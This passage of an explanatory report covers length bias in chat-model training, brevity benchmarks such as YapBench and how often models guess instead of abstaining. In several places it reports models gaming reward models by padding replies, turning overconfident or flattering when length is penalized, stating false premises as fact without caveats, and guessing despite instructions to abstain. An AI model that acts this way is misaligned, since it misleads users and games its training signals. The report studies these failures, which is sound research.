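Lack of room is not the whole problem, since Gemini and DeepSeek did worse with a limit of 3,000 words than with one of 50. The 3,000-word limit did little or no harm to GPT-5.1's performance. A word limit may make a message look like a request for finished text, which the model then tries to produce. Chen and colleagues found some support for this inside a small open model. It processed the false claim in nearly the same way with and without the surrounding task, but attended to the claim less while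 forming a response.

Asking a model to leave out caveats misled readers far more often than asking it to be short. With only a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 presented the false claim as fact in about 10 per cent of replies. When it was also told to state the answer as fact, without caveats or disclaimers, it did so in 90 per cent. A user who gives that instruction probably wants to avoid boilerplate, but would still want to know that the event they are asking about never happened.

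Both projects count false claims, so they don't measure how often a brief medical or legal answer leaves out a warning the reader needed. Users don't ask for a drug warning, just as they don't ask for a correction, which is some reason to expect that short answers leave out warnings as they do corrections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never presented the false claim as fact when the only addition was a word limit, so models don't have to behave like this. More reasoning may not be enough to fix the others. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better with subtle false premises. That comparison covered false premises in general, not brevity specifically. The paper also found almost no link between a model's resistance to misinformation and its rating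 on LM Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer, so users' votes are a poor guide to which models will correct them.

### When brevity makes a model more accurate

Brevity can also prevent errors. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and identified 115 on which small models did better than large ones. The large models tended to make mistakes on these by writing too much. When Hakim told four of the large models to be brief, with limits such as 50 words for a maths problem, their accuracy on the 115 problems rose from about 40 per cent to about two thirds.

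The size of that gain is partly due to Hakim's selection of problems that large models got wrong under the usual instructions, since almost any change of instructions had a good chance of helping. The limit didn't help the large models catch up on reading comprehension, where they had to combine information from several sentences. A stricter instruction to give only the answer reduced accuracy. These were also older open models that did their working in the reply, whereas a reasoning model can work at length and still reply in a sentence.

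### Conditions for a short answer

A short answer is safest when the question has a stable, undisputed answer. For example, "Canberra" fully answers a question about Australia's capital, whoever asks. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) argues for shorter answers to save energy, but mainly for objective, factual questions. If the answer has changed recently or the question assumes something false, the reply usually needs at least one more sentence.

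The model also needs to know enough about the reader. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that instruction which helps beginners can be useless or harmful to people who know the subject. A programmer who asks how to count the lines in a file needs only the command, while a beginner may also need to know where to type it.

The right length also depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A misread dose can put someone in hospital, whereas a poor film recommendation wastes an evening. An answer about a dose should therefore state whom the dose applies to and the model's confidence in it, even if that makes the answer several times longer.

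A short answer does less harm if the user can easily ask for more. This works when the user can see that something is missing, as when a recipe gives no oven temperature. Someone who believes Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity has no reason to ask whether he did, so the correction has to be in the first reply, even if that reply is short.

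## Why do chat models write too much, and what training corrects it?

Chat models write too much mainly because longer replies score higher in training. When two answers are equally good, people, reward models and AI judges tend to prefer the longer one, a tendency called length bias. Even if the bias is slight in the original human comparisons, replies can double in length during training. Several methods reduce it, but the simplest, a fixed penalty per word, can make a model less accurate and more confident.

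### The arithmetic of length bias

In its simplest form, a biased score is

score = quality + β × length,

where β is the bonus for each word. Suppose β is 0.0005. An answer of quality 0.7 with 400 words scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90. A better answer, of quality 0.8 with 60 words, scores 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83 and loses. At this rate, 200 extra words make up for a loss of 0.1 in quality, and adding words is usually easier than improving an answer.

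Reinforcement learning can make a model much more likely to write a reply that scores only slightly higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best a model can do when training rewards high scores and penalizes change from the starting model. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of writing each reply by e^(score/k), where k is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model wrote the two answers above equally often and k is 0.05. The longer answer's lead of 0.07 then makes it e^(1.4), or about four times, as likely as the shorter one, so between these two the trained model would write the longer, worse answer about 80 per cent of the time.

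### From human comparisons to long replies

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced length bias through each stage of training, using three sets of comparisons between answers. In the first, people judged answers to general questions. The second used upvotes to compare technical answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In the third, a model wrote a better and a worse reply as instructed.

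| | Human judgements | Upvotes | Replies written to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer reply | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The human judges preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues looked at how this happened. On most comparisons, the reward model never became confident about which reply was better. Where it did, it had usually picked the longer one, including when that was wrong. It seems to have learned a great deal from a small number of easy comparisons in which length gave the right result. (The upvote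 data look better partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.)

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored a reply only by how close it came to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained with the usual reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better.

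The experiment is better evidence that these reward models taught little beyond length than that judges simply like long answers. On the general questions, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the usual one. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but these won only 48 per cent of the time. So training towards a length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length through fuller description.

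The penalty for drifting also limits padding. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarize with and without the penalty. Removing it raised the average summary length from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58 per cent of the time.

Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits an answer's success with judges into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. The problem arises when a reward model learns to reward length itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models raise their reward without doing better work, lists length as the most commonly exploited feature. It suggests that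 length is easier to represent in a single score than subtler qualities such as conciseness.

AI judges can also make the mistake of favouring longer answers. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee with maths questions that already contained the answers. Models trained on human preferences still wrote out long calculations and sometimes introduced errors. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to choose a long wrong answer over a short right one.

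### Longer answers from unsure models

Models also write more when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with correct answers of no more than three words. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any reply of more than three tokens as wordy. Even so, Llama 3 70B gave wordy replies to 14 per cent of the questions and Mistral 7B to 74 per cent. For example, a model that had to name the costumes some teenagers were forced to wear replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", apparently hoping that one would be right. (They were bunny costumes.)

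On average, the wordy replies contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were less certain when they wrote more, and they offer an explanation. When a model is confident, one informative word is much more probable than the rest, so the reply starts with it. When the model is less confident, the probabilities are more even, and it may start with something safe, such as repeating the question, and then have to keep writing to complete the sentence.

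This doesn't show that extra words cause mistakes, since a hard question could cause both. A reply of four or five tokens is also not much like three paragraphs of padding. But the result does suggest that training models to be brief carries a risk, because the extra words may be the only sign the user gets that the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues used this sign by having Mistral 7B answer first and passing the question to GPT-4o only if the reply was wordy. The pair gave wordy replies 16 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

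### How much too long?

Borisov and colleagues released YapBench in January 2026 to measure how much models write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 English prompts. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help" or a row of smileys, which call for a brief question or acknowledgement. Another 126 ask for a simple fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a command.

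For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that length, with a minimum of zero. If the prompt asks how to count the lines in a file, the minimal answer is the 14-character command "wc -l file.txt". A 173-character reply that also explains what the command does and what it will print scores 159. The overall score is the average of the median scores in the three categories. Using medians keeps a few very long replies from dominating.

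They tested 76 models, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately. The overall scores ran from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI. A selection shows how much the categories differ:

| Model | Unclear message | Simple fact | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
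| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-5 gave the shortest answers of all the models on simple facts but wrote at length when the message was unclear. GPT-4o handled unclear messages briefly but surrounded one-line commands with explanation. When the user sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man before asking what the user had in mind.

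Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation between date and score was only 0.21. That accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation and could be chance. Claude Sonnet became wordier, going from 199.7 in version 3.5 to 285 in version 4.5, while GLM became terser, moving from last place in version 4.5 to fourth in version 4.7. A change that large between two versions of one product suggests that verbosity depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

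YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts so easy that almost any model should answer them correctly, but a model that replied "Yes" to everything would still get a nearly perfect score. The character count also doesn't distinguish useful remarks from padding. Asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is defined by low precipitation rather than heat. Many readers would want that explanation because they would otherwise suspect a mistake.

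The team also relied on its own judgement for the minimal answers, and every prompt is a single message with no earlier conversation. Borisov and colleagues plan to add false claims that need correcting and tasks where detail helps. Until then, a developer who trained a model to do well on YapBench might get one that is curt in every situation. The 76 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading models.

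### Taking length out of the comparison

One remedy corrects the measurement rather than the model. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's replies with a baseline model's, and a developer could raise a model's win rate just by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a corrected win rate. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with the length term removed.

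Suppose that, for a typical instruction, the model contributes 0.2 to the regression and its extra length contributes 0.6. The raw win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69 per cent. Without the length term it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55 per cent, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to users' votes on Chatbot Arena, later called LM Arena. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that agreement rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and RainbowPO reports a rise from 0.93 to 0.98. But users' votes may also have a length bias, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that nobody yet knew whether models could exploit the corrected score in some other way. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* describes the alternative of comparing each reply with a reference answer of similar length,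 so that there is little length difference to correct.

A better test helps a developer choose between two finished models, but it doesn't make either one write less unless the developer also changes what training rewards.

### Separating length from quality

The most direct change is to balance the comparisons, so that long and short replies are preferred equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three datasets, with very different results. With the upvote data, the trained model's replies averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and AI judges preferred them to the usual model's replies 57 per cent of the time. With the human judgements, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, at 52.6 per cent. With the replies written to order, the reward model still favoured length almost as strongly as before.

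Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together instead. A large one was meant to learn what people want. A much smaller one, with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, could learn little except simple patterns such as length. During training the two jointly predicted the human choice, so the small model could account for the effect of length and the large one didn't need to. The researchers then discarded the small model and trained the chat model with the large one alone. In one test, replies grew by 14 per cent during reinforcement learning, compared with 34 per cent with an ordinary reward model. Human judges gave the resulting chat model a 57 per cent win rate over one trained the usual way, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues say that they used few samples for the human evaluation and that the method doesn't remove the length bias completely.

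Some later reward models overcorrect and favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right one of about 171 and a padded version of the right one of about 477. A model with no length bias would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one was padded. The oldest model chose the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring the shorter wrong answer higher.

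Fein and colleagues also found that reward models were biased against expressions of doubt. When a right answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one. Training with such a reward model would discourage a chat model from warning users when an answer needs checking.

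Their remedy works inside the reward model, where each reply becomes a long list of numbers. They average the lists for padded answers and for concise ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents length. They remove that direction from every reply before the model scores it. In two dimensions, if a reply were the point (3, 4) and length ran along the first axis, removing length would leave (0, 4). The method narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without reducing accuracy, and it also reduced the penalty on hedging. It did not work well on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

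Other methods correct the score afterwards. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this raised the average result of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.11 points. Lamparth and colleagues examined the method on five reward models. Across all replies, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same request, the four strongest models now preferred shorter replies on one test and longer ones on another. Training and selection compare replies to the same request, so the overall correlation doesn't measure the bias that affects them.

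### Why a fixed penalty fails

The obvious fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for every word, but nobody knows the right amount in advance because the length bonus differs from one request to the next. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.0005 per word would cancel the bonus exactly, and the better answer would win. If the penalty were 0.001, each extra word would lower the score by 0.0005 overall. A full explanation of quality 0.8 with 300 words would then score 0.65, and a thin one of quality 0.7 with 40 words would score 0.68, so the worse answer would win because it is shorter.

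When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, the reward did not rise during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, replies got shorter, but AI judges preferred them to replies from the model trained without the penalty only 44 per cent of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues found a less obvious drawback to penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model with a strong recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, testing three penalty strengths, including zero. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words, it fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and became less reliable as a sign of whether an answer was right. Without the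 penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

The model lost fifteen points of accuracy, which is a lot for replies only 17 per cent shorter. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once a model can no longer raise its score with length, it raises it with another trait that the reward model scores highly, in this case sounding sure. Hedges already lower the score, and a length penalty lowers it further because they add words. The experiment used one small model, and a larger one might lose less accuracy.

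A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people who, according to Reddit users, were in the wrong in a personal dispute. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, presumably because disagreeing takes more explaining. Their penalized model did not become measurably more sycophantic, but the risk is still worth testing for.

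### Length in preference training

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which is called direct preference optimization. Length bias in those pairs can still carry over to the model. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a version that adds a term for the difference in length between the two replies. The term accounts for part of the preference when the longer reply won, so the model learns less from those pairs and more from pairs in which the shorter reply won. This still assumes that one rate of correction suits every request, and Lamparth and colleagues list it among five published methods for which real quality fell in at least one setting.

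*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit the relation between length and reward as a curve, rather than assuming that every extra word adds the same amount. The fiftieth word can therefore affect the reward more than the five-hundredth. In preference-training pairs selected with the corrected reward model, the preferred and rejected replies were closer in length than with other methods, and results improved on several tests. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model to separate the effect of length from that of quality, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

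*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each request and training favours those that score above the group's average. With ordinary GRPO, the replies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. Rescaling the rewards within each group to account for length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping its replies at 1,178 tokens. During training, replies first grew and then shrank as the model learned to keep its gains with fewer tokens.

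Since length hardly changed, a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain that improvement. But a score and a token count don't measure whether the model also became overconfident, and few developers check. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough to show it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

They also proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies can't show that the correction is harmless, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The trained model will write new replies, and the correction may reward something bad in those. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting replies. For a model trained to give short answers, that means counting how many hedges it dropped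 as well as how many words.

### Written criteria

A developer can also write criteria for what counts as padding and have an AI judge check each reply against them. The criteria might require the answer to come first and forbid restating the question or adding a warning unrelated to the request. Unlike a word count, a criterion can depend on the request. The judge can mark down a paragraph of background when the user asked for a simple fact, and require a correction when the question has a false premise.

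This method suits the purpose of a short answer better than any of the penalties above, but there is little direct evidence of how well it works for length. The judge may still favour longer replies, as GPT-4 did with the maths questions. Lamparth and colleagues include scores from written criteria in their analysis, so the same warning applies here. A model trained not to pad may learn to leave out whatever the criteria don't mention. A sensible list of criteria would therefore include what a reply must keep, such as an honest statement of doubt. Rewarding such statements is a separate problem, because a model can also learn to hedge everything.

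### Reasoning that the user doesn't read

A model's reasoning takes time and money, but the user may see only a summary of it or none at all. YapBench counts only the final answer where possible, and reasoning had no consistent effect on models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 without reasoning and 99.2 with it. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by about half, from 426.2 to 215, while Qwen-Plus's roughly tripled, from 267.3 to 800.3.

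Cutting a model's reasoning can do far more damage than cutting its reply. In *PaceReasoner*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer either after written reasoning or with almost none, and counted reasoning tokens separately from the answer. Their version of Qwen3-8B got 83 per cent of common-sense questions right with reasoning and 82.5 per cent without, but on school maths problems its score fell from 95 per cent with reasoning to 46 per cent without. A rival method with a length penalty averaged 61.6 per cent across four tests when it reasoned, compared with 72.3 per cent for a method with no penalty, and used no fewer reasoning tokens.

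Training can also lengthen a model's reasoning without improving it. Some versions of GRPO divide the penalty for a wrong answer evenly among its tokens, so a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer but only 0.005 in a 200-token one. This favours longer wrong answers. *R²PO* (2026) found a small effect of this kind on 100 maths problems, where GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212. A developer who wants shorter replies should measure the reasoning and the final reply separately, because a penalty meant to cut padding may also cut the working that made the answer right.

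### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI adjusts how long ChatGPT reasons separately from how long its answers are. On 10 January 2026, for example, it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at the standard and light settings because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered the extended setting, which it restored on 4 February.

Other updates dealt with the visible reply. In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use less teaser phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…" or an offer to reveal three more things. A teaser adds only a sentence, so a length penalty would barely affect it, but it makes the user send another message to get something the model could have included or left out. With an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, OpenAI promised fewer overly long replies and fewer with too many bullet points. OpenAI's notes are evidence that it saw a problem,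 but they don't explain how it trained either change or give measurements that would show whether the changes worked.

An earlier attempt to improve the length of replies went wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI noticed the problem because its automated monitoring covered more than length and had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't say whether it had meant to make replies longer or shorter, or what the flagged replies contained.

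## When should a model say that it does not know?

When a guess would do more harm than good on average, a model should say that it doesn't know. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the model needs to be before answering, and a short calculation gives the minimum probability of being right. Most tests of language models don't account for this harm, so they reward guessing. Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess.

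### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. If a mistake loses as many points as a right answer gains, λ is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a mistake loses three times as many, λ is 3 and the threshold is 75 per cent. A model that is 70 per cent sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, since 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) credit the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow and warn that using it as a training reward can teach a model to stop answering altogether.

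The rule assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. If its estimate is 90 per cent but it is right only 60 per cent of the time, it will answer when λ is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Who should set the cost of a mistake?

The harm from a wrong answer varies a great deal between tasks. A programmer who can test a suggested line of code in seconds loses little if it fails. If λ is 0.1, an attempt is worth making whenever it has more than a 9 per cent chance of working. For a drug dose, λ might be 19, so the threshold would be 95 per cent. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly says that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work can be useful when someone is coding a new feature.

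Users usually know best how much a mistake would harm them, and they can lower the threshold for answering by asking for a best guess. But a mistake sometimes harms someone other than the person asking. If a nurse asks about a dose, a wrong answer could hurt the patient, so the developer of a hospital application has good reason to set a minimum threshold that nurses can't lower. The company that trains the model has to choose a default for users who don't mention the stakes.

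The threshold also depends on what happens after the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives abstention its own reward, r, to reflect the value of passing the problem to a human expert or a stronger model. Including r in the calculation above changes the threshold to (λ + r) / (1 + λ). If λ is 1 and r is 0.4, the model should be 70 per cent sure before it answers, compared with 50 per cent when r is 0.

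Davidov and colleagues trained a small add-on network to estimate, while a model works on a problem, how likely it is to reach the right answer. The model stops when the estimate falls too low. On olympiad maths problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16 per cent right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 per cent of the problems, 64 per cent of its remaining answers were right. Out of 100 problems, that is about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 right and 84 wrong. Abstaining therefore loses about 10 right answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones, which gives a higher score if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 0.12 of the credit for a right one.

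### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 0. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

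Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should sometimes produce falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues generalize this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting an even mix of valid and false statements. They prove that, roughly, a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

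Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about four more right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. If the test deducted one point for each false answer, the second model would score 28, and if it deducted three, the model would score −44.

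Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a threshold to the instructions of existing tests. The instructions might tell a model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure needs to be given the threshold to decide whether to answer, and when tests state it, the same model can do well at every threshold. They want this change in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because they expect the many tests that reward guessing to outweigh a few separate tests of hallucination.

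### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong, and show that such tests are common. But they don't train models under different scoring rules, so they can't measure how much the tests contribute to guessing. The tests plausibly contribute a good deal, since developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model. Reward models are another source of pressure. Fein and colleagues found that they give lower scores to correct answers that begin with an expression of doubt, and new test instructions wouldn't change that.

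Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Their lower limits on error apply to pretrained models, and they explain what happens after pretraining by pointing to scoring rules, which people can change. Some readers have taken the argument too far, including the website Live in the Future, which cites it to call confident error "structurally inevitable."

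Giving a model a search engine reduces its errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a test that grades answers only as right or wrong then still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help much with mistakes in counting or reasoning.

At least one prominent ranking of AI models now takes guessing into account. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on factual questions a weight of 10 per cent in the company's overall index, and avoiding false answers a weight of 5 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that Google model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so developers have some reason to compete on reducing them too.

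### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the model's chance of being right is zero because there is no right answer to give. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included five kinds of trouble:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question leaves out something the answer depends on.
- The question rests on a false premise.
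- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The model's information is out of date.

A confident, definite answer to any of the five kinds of question is a mistake. Depending on the kind, the best reply may be a clarifying question, a correction or a web search instead of "I don't know".

Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason before they reply made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in maths and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. One likely reason is that the training mostly uses problems that have answers and rewards the model for reaching them.

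Models may have much of the information they need to abstain correctly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet the models often fail to abstain. Similarly, Lachenmaier and colleagues found that many wrong replies to impossible maths problems mentioned the flaw but still gave an answer. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may have changed.

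### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The questions are hard and very specific. For example, one asks which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The models can't search, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

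Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

So the rate leaves out every question the model got right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer on the rest. The figures for October and November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), range from 4 to 59 per cent:

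| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These models guessed even though the instructions invited them to abstain, so they may well guess more often in ordinary use. The gap between companies is also far too wide for the difficulty of the questions to explain. Google's models show that a leading model can abstain most of the time when it would otherwise be wrong.

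A developer can also reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis then removed the easiest questions from the test, so the later rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

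Other figures called "hallucination rates" can measure something quite different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. These figures can't be compared with the 51 per cent from Artificial Analysis, although both companies found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

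### Why the rate needs accuracy beside it

A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by never answering. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for factual knowledge.

The rate can even go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 50 per cent. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to skip, it makes the same 20 mistakes, but its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent.

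For this reason Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. These figures imply a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but wrong answers to only about 12 per cent of all questions.

The net score sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1, and that choice affects the ranking. When the test launched in 2025, GPT-5 got 39 per cent of the questions right and about 49 per cent wrong, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 per cent right and about 22 per cent wrong. Haiku therefore had the better net score, roughly −6 against −10. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. GPT-5 would then have ranked higher, with a score of about 14 against about 5 for Haiku.

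They also note that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36. No model abstained on more than 58 per cent of the questions. The instructions don't state the penalty for a mistake, so the test doesn't fully follow what Kalai and colleagues propose.

### Hedges and partial answers

A model that isn't sure can do more than answer or abstain. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

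1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

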